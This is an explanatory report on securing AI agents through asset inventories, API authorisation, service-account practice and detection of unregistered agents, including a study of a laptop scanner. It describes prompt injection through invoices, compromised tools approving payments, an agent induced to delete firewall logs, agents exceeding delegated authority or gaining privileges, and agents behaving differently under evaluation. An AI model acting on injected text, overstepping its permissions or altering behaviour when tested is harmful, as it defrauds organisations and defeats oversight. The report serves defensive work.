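# Securing AI agents with software-asset and API security practices: inventory, permissions and lifecycle management

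## Existing security practice and what AI agents change

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses an action, has a tool carry it out, and uses the result to choose the next one. Businesses use agents to write code, answer customers, sort security alerts and process paperwork. An agent needs access to real systems to do this work, so somebody has to decide what access to grant, notice when it causes trouble, and withdraw it when the work ends.

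For ordinary software, organisations already keep lists of the programs they run and manage the accounts under which those programs log in. They also control what callers may do through an application programming interface (API), the set of requests that one program accepts from another. Government agencies and standards bodies spent much of 2026 advising organisations to extend these practices to agents. How well the advice works depends on how closely an agent resembles the software for which the practices were developed.

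### The loop of model, tool call and result

A language model on its own only produces text. In an agent, a surrounding program sends the model a task and descriptions of the available tools. The model answers with either a finished reply or a tool call, which is a request to run a function outside the model, such as reading a file, querying a database or making a payment. The program runs the function, adds the result to the text that the model receives, and calls the model again. This repeats until the model returns a finished reply or the program ends the loop. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) emphasize this repetition in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and guidance for government and industry. They note that an agent may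 fetch tools and data for the model many times within one task, and that the model works from different material after each fetch.

A hypothetical company uses an agent for accounts payable. The agent reads invoices from a mailbox, matches them to the company's purchase orders, updates supplier records, schedules payments and drafts replies. When an invoice arrives for twelve office chairs, the model calls the mailbox tool to read it and the purchase-order tool to find an order for twelve chairs at the same price. It then calls the payment tool and saves a short draft confirming the payment date. The next invoice has no order number. The model might search for the supplier by name, look through older messages, or draft a question to the sender. The company wanted an agent because it can handle cases like this without a programmer writing a rule for them, but without a rule, the security team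 can't predict which of these actions the agent will take.

Every task on the list needs some access, and the access usually covers more than the task.

| Task | Access the agent needs | What the same access also permits |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoices | Reading the accounts-payable mailbox | Reading every other message in it |
| Match invoices to orders | Reading purchase orders | Reading the prices agreed with other suppliers |
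| Update supplier records | Writing to the supplier database | Changing the bank account that receives a supplier's payments |
| Schedule payments | Creating payments in the finance system | Paying the wrong party, or paying one invoice twice |
| Draft replies | Saving drafts in the mailbox | Putting confidential details into a message that a clerk may then send |

Anyone can send an email to that mailbox. The model receives the operator's instructions and the invoice as text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. It may therefore treat a line in an invoice such as "our bank details have changed, please update our record before paying" as a command. Text in an agent's input that the agent wrongly treats as instructions is called prompt injection, and all existing defences against it are partial.

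An agent also needs a way to learn which tools exist. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, is widely used for this. An MCP server is a program that offers tools. The agent's software connects to the server and gets a list of each tool's name, plain-language description and input format. When the model picks a tool, the agent's software sends the call to the server, which runs it and returns the result. Developers can therefore connect one agent to many services without writing a new connector for each. Booth and colleagues explain that MCP relies on older standards for login and permission, chiefly OAuth, which lets a person allow one program to use another on their behalf without handing over a password.

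Two features of this arrangement have no close parallel in ordinary software. The operator of an MCP server can change the tools it offers without anyone changing the agent, and the tools' descriptions affect what the model does. In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and the cyber security agencies of its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) issued joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It warns that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, and recommends a standard format for descriptions that excludes persuasive language.

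### Asset lists, APIs and service accounts

An organisation cannot patch or remove software it does not know about, so software asset management requires a list of installed programs, an owner for each, and a decision about when to update it and when to remove it. Under the CIS Controls, a widely used set of security measures from the non-profit Center for Internet Security (CIS), an organisation records each program's title, publisher, installation date and business purpose, and reviews the list at least twice a year. It also checks that the publisher still supports each program, and either removes unauthorised software or documents an exception.

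Programs also contain components, many written by outside authors, so buyers increasingly ask for a bill of materials, which is a machine-readable list of the components in a system. The equivalent for agents is an agent register, the organisation's authoritative list of its agents with their owners, components and permissions. An agent in use that the organisation has not approved or recorded is an unregistered agent, which security writers often call a "shadow agent". The inventory approach applies well to agents in principle, but unregistered agents can be hard to detect because an employee can create one by typing a paragraph of instructions into a service the company already pays for, without anything new appearing on any machine.

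API security likewise begins with a list, this time of endpoints, the addresses at which a program accepts requests. Its other half is authorisation, meaning a check on what each caller may do. A caller normally presents an access token, a credential, usually short-lived, that shows what the caller may do. The token's scope is the set of operations and resources that it covers. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of common security failings, put out its most recent list of the ten main API risks in 2023, and several entries bear directly on agents:

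- Broken object level authorisation, the top entry, means that the program checks whether a caller may view invoices but not whether the caller may view *this* invoice. Changing 1001 to 1002 in the request then brings up somebody else's.
- Broken function level authorisation, the fifth, lets an ordinary caller reach an operation meant for administrators, such as deleting a supplier.
- Unrestricted access to sensitive business flows, the sixth, covers harm from requests that are each perfectly valid, as when a program buys up every ticket to a concert.
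- Improper inventory management, the ninth, is the forgotten endpoint: an old version that still answers requests after everyone has stopped maintaining it.
- Unsafe consumption of APIs, the tenth, arises because developers trust data from another company's service more than they trust what a user types.

The remedy for the first two is to check every request at a point the caller cannot bypass. An agent likewise needs an enforcement point, a component outside the model that allows or blocks each tool call. If the check were inside the model, a prompt injection that changed the model's choices would also change the check.

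A service account is an account that a program uses instead of a person. Non-human identity is a broader term for any digital identity that software holds, including service accounts, API keys and agents. Nobody notices when one of these accounts falls idle, because there is no resignation or absence to draw attention to it. Administrators also put off changing passwords because they are unsure what will break. Each account therefore needs a named owner, a stated purpose, credentials that expire, a regular review (at least quarterly under the CIS Controls) and a working way to revoke a credential or permission, meaning to withdraw it before it expires.

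AI agents add delegation, the passing of authority from a person to an agent or from one agent to another. Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, invents a case in which a company treats an agent like a service account. A team in a hurry gives a purchasing assistant an existing service account with broad permissions. Although nobody steals a password, auditors find two weeks later that the agent has placed orders beyond its delegated authority, renewed contracts at outdated prices, and changed suppliers' bank details, which the finance system approved automatically. Some of the causes Bradshaw lists, such as long-lived credentials and the lack of a named sponsor, are ordinary service-account failings that a quarterly review might have caught. Others are specific to agents, above all that nobody had declared or enforced how much the assistant could do without asking.

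### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The main rule behind all three disciplines is least privilege, which gives a user or program only the permissions its task needs. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included it among their design principles for shared computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They had accidents in mind as much as attacks, since a program with few permissions can do little damage when it fails, whatever the cause. Security teams now use the term "blast radius" for everything an agent could read, change or damage if somebody misused it or it made a bad decision, and least privilege is the most direct way to reduce it. Saltzer and Schroeder also called for a check on every access to every object, and the enforcement point derives from this principle, which they named complete mediation.

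Least privilege does not protect a program that needs strong permissions and takes requests from people who lack them. Norm Hardy described this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), using a case from a commercial time-sharing system. A compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the same directory held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the bills, although the user had no permission to change them. A confused deputy is a program that is induced to use its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority.

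The accounts-payable agent is in the same position as the compiler. A stranger's email supplies the new bank account number, and the agent uses its own authority to make the change. One scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners follows this pattern. In it, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to modify contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look normal because every entry carries the name of a trusted agent.

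### What a reviewer can learn from code

Suppose that before adopting the agent, the company used a script for the same job, running under a service account that someone had set up years earlier with 40 permissions. A reviewer could read the script and see that it used only 4 of them: reading the mailbox, reading purchase orders, creating payments and saving drafts. A careful reviewer would remove the other 36, because anyone who stole the account's password could use them. But the script itself would not use them, for example to issue refunds, unless someone changed its code.

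That review stops working when an agent uses the same account, because the agent's code contains only the loop and the model chooses the actions. The agent may use any of the 40 permissions in any order, so a run of five actions could take 40⁵ forms, or about 102 million, where a simple script has a handful. Cutting the account to 4 permissions reduces the figure to 4⁵, or 1,024. This count is crude, since it ignores the inputs to each action (how much to pay, and to whom) and includes absurd sequences alongside plausible ones. It still suggests why surplus permissions matter much more with an agent, and why removing them does not make its behavior as predictable as the script's.

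The argument assumes that the agent's tools expose all 40 permissions. This is true of a general tool such as a command line or a free-form database query, but five narrow tools may expose fewer. In that case, the tool list limits the agent as a permission list would, until someone adds a tool.

*Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that organisations using agents must trust a system's judgment as well as its execution. The same input can produce different behaviour on different days, so nobody can specify or test an agent completely. When an agent fails, the failure cannot be traced to a line of code. A compromised agent may produce work that looks legitimate but is subtly wrong. When a developer retrains the model to remove a flaw, it is hard to confirm that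 the flaw is gone.

Some of this overstates the contrast between traditional software and AI agents. Hayum and colleagues describe the decision boundaries of traditional software as visible to the developer and open to exhaustive testing, which is true of a short script but not of a finance package with millions of lines of code that the customer usually cannot read. Ordinary software often surprises its owners. Hardy's compiler followed its fixed code exactly while it destroyed the billing records. In SQL injection, someone types database commands into a form and a badly written program runs them, treating data as instructions just as in prompt injection. Accounts clerks also choose their own actions, and companies manage this by limiting payments and having different people add suppliers and pay them.

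A company can also have its programmers fix the steps instead of letting the model choose them. Their code could fetch each invoice, have the model extract the supplier, amount and order number, compare these with the order, and schedule the payment if they match. A reviewer can then once again tell which permissions the system uses, although by the definition above it is hardly an agent any more. Many designs fall somewhere between this and a free choice of tools. Hayum and colleagues point out that an attacker can change less in an agent that fixes its steps in advance than in one that can revise its plan as it works, and the Five Eyes agencies recommend explicit control flows to limit an agent's planning. Fixed steps make the system less flexible, so an invoice without an order number goes back to a clerk. Attackers can also still tamper with the data that passes between the steps. If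 the workflow takes the bank account number from the invoice, a forged invoice will send the money to the wrong account even though the steps run in the approved order.

So the difference looks like one of degree. Some organisations disagree. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, told NIST that threats to agents differ in kind from traditional software threats. In practice, this dispute matters less to a reviewer than whether anyone can state, before a run begins, which permissions the software will use. This is possible for the script and the fixed workflow, but not for an agent that can freely choose its tools, so the reviewer has to assume that the agent will at some point use everything it can reach.

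An agent's permission list reliably limits what it can reach only if the surrounding systems are well secured. In the NIST post *Back to the Future* (27 August 2026), staff members Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo warn that even an agent with strictly limited authorisation may gain further privileges by exploiting a vulnerability or finding a credential that someone left unsecured.

### How official guidance builds on existing practice

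The Five Eyes agencies say organisations should handle AI systems within established security frameworks, not as a separate discipline, because these systems run on software and hardware and communicate over networks. Much of their guidance would be familiar to any administrator: least privilege, separate identities, logging and tested incident plans. An appendix lists conventional measures to have in place before the first agent goes live. The agencies acknowledge, however, that tools for securing agents have gaps, that the relevant standards are immature, and that governance designed for people does not always carry over. They also warn that the older habit of checking permissions only once, at start-up, fails with agents because an attacker who takes over a component later can exploit the stale approval.

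The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, this excludes the accounts-payable agent, which handles bank details and moves money. Yet the agencies' scenarios include agents that handle procurement, billing and refunds, so they evidently expect organisations to use agents for riskier tasks than they recommend.

CIS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents Companion Guide* (2026), published on 20 April, goes through version 8.1 of the CIS Controls and explains how each relevant safeguard applies to an agent's planning, tool use and multi-step work. CIS presents the existing controls as the foundation but accepts that some parts of an agent need new patterns. It also offers companion guides for MCP and language models. For an organisation that already reports against the CIS Controls, this is probably the easiest place to start, because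 the owners, evidence and review dates already exist.

NIST takes a similar position to the Five Eyes agencies but focuses more on identity. Fisher and Galluzzo regard most of the problems in early deployments, such as shared passwords and long-lived keys, as ones that identity specialists have worked on for decades. They call today's standards the foundation for future agent protocols, without claiming that the foundation is complete. They write that agents work faster and at greater scale than people and may try several unpredictable routes to a goal. In their concept paper, Booth and colleagues ask how an organisation can establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict, at deployment, which actions it will need.

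That paper began a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds working examples of security designs from commercial products. The paper appeared on 5 February 2026, with comments open until 2 April. It drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a conference talk in November. The project is still at an early stage, and its NCCoE page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists its status as "Soliciting Comments". ("SI" stands for "super intelligence" and replaces the "AI" of the original title.) The centre now takes feedback on a rolling basis instead of in fixed comment periods. It plans to demonstrate identification, authentication and authorisation for agents in its laboratory and to publish a practice guide with the details. The first phase covers agents inside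 enterprises and excludes external agents from untrusted sources, such as a supplier's agent that contacts a company about unpaid invoices.

The centre has released a summary of the comments through the project's online resource hub. Fisher and Galluzzo drew the topics of their August post from the same comments and from talks with industry. The topics, which give a fair idea of respondents' concerns, are people lending their credentials to agents, static keys, overly broad access, agents that run under an employee's own account, and too much reliance on human approval of each step. On credential lending, they report that companies and identity vendors agree that each agent should have its own identifier, credentials and permissions. The Digital Chamber, a digital-asset trade association that submitted comments, made building from existing standards its core principle. A second post in the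 NIST series, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), followed on 27 October.

In January, a different part of NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), opened a separate consultation on agent security in general with *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, report wide agreement among commenters both that agents bring novel threats and that fundamental security principles remain relevant but need adapting. An outside digest, the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), describes a consensus that NIST's digital identity guidelines are the right base but incomplete for agents. People who answer a standards body's consultation may well favor standards more than most people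 do, so this agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks.

### The objection about reach and use

The main criticism of this approach is that permissions limit what an agent can access but not how it uses that access. One reader made this point in a comment under the August post and concluded that organisations cannot simply extend identity management to agents. Another reader raised the problem of drift, in which an agent switches tools, hands work to a second agent or finds another route to its goal. Each authorisation is valid, but nobody can tell whether the combined actions still match what the person originally approved.

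Narrower permissions can prevent some misuse of agents, but not all of it. In another of the Five Eyes scenarios, an organisation gives a software-update agent broad write access, and a malicious insider asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both. Narrower permissions would prevent the log tampering, because an update agent doesn't need to write to the logs. They would also prevent the forged change of bank details if the agent could correct a supplier's address but only a person could edit the bank account field. An accounts-payable agent, however, needs permission to schedule payments. If a fraudster on the supplier list sends a plausible invoice that quotes a real order number, for goods that never arrived, the agent can pay it without exceeding its permissions. Permitted actions have already caused harm in real incidents.

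Existing practice addresses harm from valid requests better than its critics acknowledge. The sixth entry on OWASP's API list covers such harm, and accountants required proof of delivery and a second signature long before payments were automated. These controls check each transaction, whereas a permission covers a whole class of them. But they mostly depend on human review, and an agent can produce transactions faster than people can review them.

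Some critics want to judge an agent's conduct before it gets any access. The Box Commons, a small group, argues in its *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) that an agent's identity is incomplete without a verified record of safe behaviour, and that authorisation for sensitive work should require a certificate of that record, linked to insurance. The idea has obvious appeal for a finance department, but its weak point is the testing. The Five Eyes agencies caution that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation, and that current evaluation methods can be sensitive to small changes of wording and capture only part of real conditions. A certificate based on such tests would be weak evidence of how the accounts-payable agent will handle next month's invoices, and weaker still once the supplier has replaced the model with a newer version.

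## Finding the agents in use

Certificates, permission lists and enforcement points help only with agents that the organisation knows about, and a list of installed software shows only some of the agents in use. For example, an accounts clerk might set up an agent to match invoices to orders and tell no one. If the agent is a commercial desktop product, it appears on the list. If it is an assistant that the clerk turns on in the finance vendor's web application, it doesn't appear, because nothing is installed on the laptop. If it is forty lines of Python that a chatbot wrote, the list shows only Python, which other staff use for ordinary work.

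The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, lists similar routes in *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments*: a plugin, a workflow built without code, a new feature in an online service, and a quick internal script. It argues that covering every place where employees create agents matters more than adding unknown agents to a list. No single source covers all these places, so a search has to combine several.

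### Where agents leave traces

| Where to look | Agents it reveals | Agents it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Installed software, including editor extensions | Commercial coding and desktop agents, in use or not | Home-made scripts; agents in a vendor's cloud |
| Running processes | Products, scripts and local models that are running at that moment | Agents that stop before the next look; agents in a vendor's cloud |
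| MCP configuration files | Agents with tools connected, even when idle | Agents that do not use MCP |
| OAuth grants | Outside services, including cloud agents, that an employee has let into company mail or files | Scripts and local agents that use a password, an API key or an open browser session |
| API keys | Scripts and applications that call a model on the company's account | Scripts that use an employee's personal key; local models, which usually need none |
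| Cloud and SaaS logs | Agents in the company's cloud accounts and in vendors' applications | Most agents on laptops; vendor features that produce no log |
| Traffic to model providers | Products and scripts that call an outside model through the company network | Local models; agents in a vendor's cloud; many laptops outside the office |

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, reviewed several of these sources while building Agent Detector, an open-source program that searches Windows laptops for agents. They note that configuration files reveal an agent even when it is not running. Claude Desktop, Codex, Cursor and other products keep a list of MCP servers in the user's folder. Some also read a second list inside each project, which Agent Detector does not check. Files can also lead to false detections. An earlier version of Agent Detector reported the remains of a GitHub coding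 agent on a machine that did not have it, because a different GitHub product had started using the same folder.

OAuth grants are often the best trace of an agent that runs in a vendor's cloud and works on company mail or files. The company's login system records each outside application an employee has authorized and the scope of its access. It generally doesn't record whether a language model chooses the application's actions, so someone has to ask about each application on the list.

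A company can find scripts that use AI models by tracing their API keys, the secret strings that programs use to identify themselves to a service. The company's account with a model provider lists its keys and their use, and code scanners find keys that developers left in their files. But several programs can share one key, and a key that an employee pays for personally doesn't appear in the company's account.

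Logs from cloud platforms and from SaaS (software that a vendor runs and customers use online) cover agents that never run on a laptop. Vendors can easily count the agents on their own platforms. The figure in the title of Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents* (2026) comes from the company's November 2025 usage data on agents that customers built with two of its tools. A customer can count agents this way only on platforms it administers, and an agent that runs under an employee's own account may look like the employee in the logs.

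*AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) proposes reading the records of LangSmith and Datadog, which developers use to monitor applications built on language models, and registering every undocumented system that appears there. This would catch undeclared projects that a team monitors, but it would miss the clerk's script, because few people set up monitoring for forty lines of Python.

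Many companies also send web traffic through a proxy that matches it against a catalogue of online services. The proxy records a connection to a model provider but not the program that made it, so an approved application and an unapproved script look the same. A model that runs in a program such as Ollama on the laptop needs no outside connection. It can be detected instead as a running process, a folder of model files, or a port (a numbered address on the machine) where the program waits for requests.

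### The Agent Detector study

Canale and Soulis sort the agents found on company laptops into nine classes: command-line coding agents, desktop agents, code editors built around AI, AI extensions for other editors, programs that run models locally, AI browsers, frameworks for building agents, home-made agents, and supporting infrastructure such as MCP servers. They list six layers of evidence: the software's identity (its file name, location or signature), the processes it starts, its network connections, installation records, configuration, and the history that Windows keeps of programs that have run. On their test machine, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, left evidence in all six. A short Python script that behaved the same way left evidence in only two: it connected to a model provider and started a shell (the program that runs typed commands).

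The script has no product name to search for, but Canale and Soulis argue that looking for agent-like behaviour cannot work on its own. They divide what an observer can see of a program into its behaviour (the processes it starts, the number and timing of its connections) and the names attached to it, including the names of the services it contacts. Two programs are "behavioural twins" if they have the same behaviour but different names attached. A detector that uses only behaviour must give the same answer for both, so if only one is an agent, the detector either misses it or raises a false alarm about the other.

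It is easy to write ordinary automation that behaves exactly like an AI agent. For example, a script that polls a model provider and passes commands to a shell becomes ordinary automation with identical behaviour if it polls a public index of software packages instead. Canale and Soulis call this argument trivial and accept that it is limited, because real agents may differ from real automation in finer details, such as the rhythm in which a model's answer arrives. They did not test a detector that uses these details.

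Agent Detector therefore starts by identifying agents. It has a catalogue of 39 tools and 184 entries for model services. It finds which programs are connected to one of those services, then checks whether those programs have started a shell. It also reads configuration, installation records and history.

Canale and Soulis ran the test on one Windows laptop in November 2026. They wrote 12 synthetic agents, most of which kept a connection to a real model provider and sent harmless commands to a shell. The agents used invalid keys, so no model answered. Three more programs were AI components rather than agents: a program that loaded a file named like a library for running models, an MCP server on its own, and a script that called a model but had no tools. The 9 benign workloads were three twins, five routine developer jobs such as downloading packages and compiling code, and a loop of version-control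 commands that had inherited a setting for reaching a model. Each test lasted about half a minute, during which Agent Detector scanned three times. The researchers ran the whole set five times as an ordinary user and five times as an administrator.

The comparison included a detector that recognised products only by their file names, and two behavioural rules. The narrow rule flagged any interpreter (a program such as Python that runs scripts) that had an encrypted web connection and had started a shell. The broad rule flagged any program that met the same two conditions. The table counts what each detector flagged in most of the five runs under an ordinary user account.

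| Detector | Agents found, of 12 | Benign workloads flagged, of 9 | AI components found, of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product file names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow behavioural rule | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Broad behavioural rule | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 3 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and a routine package installation. The broad rule also flagged two of the laptop's everyday programs, a code editor and Windows Explorer. Both rules missed an agent that used a local model and one that controlled a browser instead of a shell. The narrow rule also missed an agent whose interpreter file had been renamed. In the administrator runs, Agent Detector found 11 of the 12 agents and again flagged no benign workload.

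Canale and Soulis say that the score of 12 out of 12 overstates the detector's performance. It found two of the agents in only three runs out of five. Canale and Soulis had also corrected earlier versions after seeing them fail on this same bench, and every scan came within seconds of an agent's start, when its traces are freshest. With so few agents, a perfect score is also compatible with a true detection rate of 74%. The two rules failed exactly where the twin argument predicts, so the bench is better evidence of their weakness than of how Agent Detector would perform across a real company.

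### What the detector could not see

Agent Detector missed three agents that Canale and Soulis ran separately to test its limits. The first reached its model through an intermediate server whose address was not in the catalogue. The second ran for five seconds and stopped before the scan. The third ran inside WSL 2, a Linux system within Windows whose processes do not appear in the Windows tables. The study did not cover agents in a vendor's cloud.

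Agent Detector can also miss agents because of how it identifies model providers. Many providers share network addresses with unrelated websites, so the detector checks which provider names the laptop has recently looked up. Windows keeps these records for only a few minutes. In one experiment, agents for four such providers stayed connected for six minutes, and the detector could not identify any of their connections after 295 seconds. For OpenAI, the limit was about a minute. The detector normally scans once an hour, so it will usually miss an agent that opens one connection and keeps it open. Connections to Anthropic's published address range stay identifiable because only its own service uses those addresses.

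Many agents are also visible only part of the time. One synthetic agent called its model every ten seconds and closed the connection five seconds later. Canale and Soulis scanned for it 40 times at random intervals and found it 15 times.

Repeated scans are more likely to find the agent. If each scan independently has a one-in-three chance of finding it, the chance that at least one of five scans does is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 87%. The experiment was small, so the chance per scan could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 54%, which would put the chance for five scans between 73% and 98%.

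The assumption that scans are independent of one another is the weaker one. On the main bench, the scans fell at almost the same point in this agent's cycle every time, and the detector found it in three of the five ordinary-user runs and in none of the administrator runs. A script that runs for two minutes at half past each hour will escape a scanner that runs on the hour, however long the scanning continues. Scanning at random times removes that problem. Continuously logging new processes and name lookups would also catch short-lived agents, but it produces far more data, and Canale and Soulis did not test it.

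### A model of how unregistered agents multiply

Employees have always adopted software without permission, but they mostly adopted programs that somebody else had made. An agent can write new scripts, set up MCP servers and schedule automations, and some of these may call a model and create more. Canale and Soulis express this as a monthly model:

X(t+1) = (1 − δ + σφ) · X(t) + ρ · A(t)

X is the number of unapproved items in the organisation, and A is the number of employees who use an unapproved agent. Each of these employees creates ρ new items a month. A share δ of all items goes out of use each month because the organisation finds them or people abandon them. A share φ of the items is agentic, and each agentic item creates σ new items a month without human help.

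The stock of items keeps growing unless the monthly retirement rate, δ, exceeds σφ. Suppose a fifth of the items are agentic and each creates one new item every two months, so that σφ is 0.10. If the organisation retires 5% of items a month, the stock eventually grows by about 5% a month and doubles roughly every 14 months, even if no more employees take up agents. If it retires 15% a month, and every employee uses an unapproved agent and creates half an item a month, the stock levels off at 0.5 / (0.15 − 0.10), or 10 items per employee.

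The paper illustrates the model with values chosen to show the different outcomes, not with measurements. It reports no known measurement of σ, the rate on which the exponential case depends, and doesn't claim that any organisation is above the threshold. People may well abandon agent-written scripts quickly, which would raise δ without action by a security team. The model is useful for identifying what an organisation can change. Approved alternatives lower A, limits on what agents may install lower ρ and σ, and finding agents makes it possible to retire them deliberately.

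### How common unregistered agents are

The most direct figure comes from a January 2026 survey of 418 IT and security professionals, announced in the Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026). In the survey, 82% said they had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, and 41% said they had done so more than once. Yet 68% were highly confident that they could see their agents. The headline overstates the result, because an agent that has been discovered is no longer unknown. Respondents most often found such agents in internal automation and scripting environments (51%) and on language-model platforms (47%). A list of installed software doesn't cover either of these well. The Cloud Security Alliance's survey report, *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), adds that 59% described their monitoring as largely periodic. Token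 Security, which sells agent-discovery software, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

In an earlier survey, the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), 54% of respondents reported between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents. That range is too wide to distinguish organizations with one such agent from those with a hundred. The 445 respondents answered in September and November 2025. Zenity, another seller of agent security, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

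Telemetry, the data that software sends back about its own use, does not rely on people to count what they cannot see. Snyk's *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (June 2026) found at least one MCP server in 50.8% of the environments and two or more AI coding environments in 43%. These are probably the best available figures on what developers have installed. They do not show how much of this software employers had approved, and they come from a company that sells the scanning.

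Several widely quoted numbers measure something else:

- Microsoft states that 29% of employees have used unsanctioned agents for work. Its footnote traces this to a survey of about 1,700 data security professionals in July and August 2025, not of employees in general. Microsoft sells tools for managing agents.
- Snyk's *Enterprises Are Blind to Two-Thirds of Their Own AI Attack Surface* (2026) compares the number of models with the number of all AI components in about 1.39 million code repositories. In the company's earlier edition, Snyk's *2026 State of Agentic AI Adoption* (2026), the averages were 0.24 models and 0.68 components per repository. The missing two-thirds are therefore datasets, frameworks and other parts that a list of models leaves out. They are not unregistered agents, although Canale and Soulis cite the figure as evidence that organisations fail to find most of theirs.
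- Reco, a security company, observed that four in five AI tools ran without oversight from IT, as Muncaster (2026), in *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds*, reported in August. Adebayo (2026), in *Shadow AI is already inside your company*, adds that small companies averaged 414 unsanctioned tools per 1,000 employees. Reco counted AI tools, many of which are presumably chatbots.
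- IBM's 2026 study of data breaches at 602 organisations puts incidents with unapproved AI at 43% of breached organisations, up from 20%, according to Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi (2026), in *Governing at Machine Speed*. This too covers AI of every kind, and only in organisations that had suffered a breach.

Together the surveys make it likely that most large organisations have some agents they don't know about. None of the figures gives the share of an organisation's agents that are unregistered. Canale and Soulis suggest measuring this by running their detector silently on a group of real laptops for a few weeks, but they have not done so.

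### Blocking, informing and registering

A security team that finds an unregistered agent can block it, tell its user about the rules, or invite the user to register it. Agent Detector shows the user a window that names the tools it found and links to the company's AI policy. The user must tick a box to close the window. It returns at every scan while the agent remains, but Agent Detector never blocks the agent.

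Canale and Soulis defend showing a notice instead of blocking unapproved agents. They argue that most people who use these agents mean well and may not know that a policy exists, and that blocking moves them to personal devices and websites where the company sees even less. They add that other products can already block programs when necessary. They cite fairly good evidence that people hide their use. In a 2025 survey of 48,000 people by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 61% of employees had avoided revealing when they used AI at work. But nobody has yet tested whether the notice changes what people do, and one that appears every hour may only teach them to tick the box. The notice also does nothing about people who hide an agent on purpose.

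Registration can reveal agents that scans miss, such as the assistant in the finance vendor's application, if declaring them is easier than keeping quiet. A short form, an answer within a day or two and no penalty for past use would help. The full entry in the register can follow. Registration depends on honesty, so it cannot replace searching, but it leaves fewer agents to find.

For most staff, a notice that links to such a form seems a better first response than blocking the agent. Blocking makes sense where a single bad run could do serious harm. For example, a company might reasonably allow only approved programs on machines that can release payments, and let developers elsewhere register the agents they already use.

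Searching laptops for agents also monitors employees. Agent Detector reads no prompts or documents, but Canale and Soulis warn that hourly findings form a record of when a person works with an agent. Under European data protection law, the employer needs a legal basis for this monitoring and must inform staff. A French company with at least fifty employees must also consult its works council first.

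### Estimating how many agents remain unseen

The overlap between two searches for agents gives a rough estimate of how many agents both searches missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. Suppose OAuth grants reveal 60 agents, network traffic reveals 50, and 30 agents appear on both lists. The OAuth search found 30 of the 50 agents on the traffic list, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all agents, then the 60 it found imply a total of 100. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two search totals divided by the overlap, which here is 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. The two lists together contain 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different agents, so about 20 are on neither list.

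This estimate assumes that an agent on one list is no more likely than any other agent to be on the second. In practice it usually is, because well-known products leave traces in many places, while small, unusual scripts leave few. Suppose the company also has 40 scripts that use local models and hold no OAuth grants. Neither search can find them, so the lists and the estimate stay the same, but the true total is 140 and 60 agents remain unseen. If the searches were independent across all 140, they would have only about 21 agents in common. The extra overlap makes each search look more thorough than it is, so the estimate is too low.

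The estimate can also be too high. A laptop scan and a SaaS platform's logs cover almost entirely different agents, so very few appear on both lists and the formula gives a far too large total. The same happens if one agent has different names on the two lists. The team also has to count the same thing in both places. Microsoft's endpoint security product treats each combination of user, device and type of agent as one agent, so ten clerks with the same program count as ten agents, whereas an OAuth list may show a single application.

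### Checking that discovery works

The most direct test is to plant agents and see whether the search finds them. Someone outside the search team can set up a commercial product, a home-made script, a local model and a workflow on a SaaS platform, then record which ones the team reports and how long it takes. The script should run at irregular times and use a provider with shared addresses, because finding an easy target is weak evidence that the search works. Canale and Soulis have published their synthetic agents, which need no paid account and send no company data.

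The team also has to know that the scanner is running. Agent Detector writes a summary after every scan, even when it finds nothing, and Canale and Soulis recommend an alert when a machine has not sent one for more than a day. Each report also lists what the scanner could not read, so that nobody takes an empty result as proof that there are no agents.

Even those explanations need testing. An earlier version of Agent Detector found none of the synthetic agents whose providers share addresses, and its reports listed a lack of administrator rights as the reason. Canale and Soulis found the real cause, an error in how the program looked up recent provider names, only after they ran it as an administrator and got the same result. A team that trusted the report would have granted the rights and still missed the agents. The catalogue also goes out of date as vendors rename products and add addresses,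 so teams should repeat the test with planted agents after every update to the scanner or to Windows.

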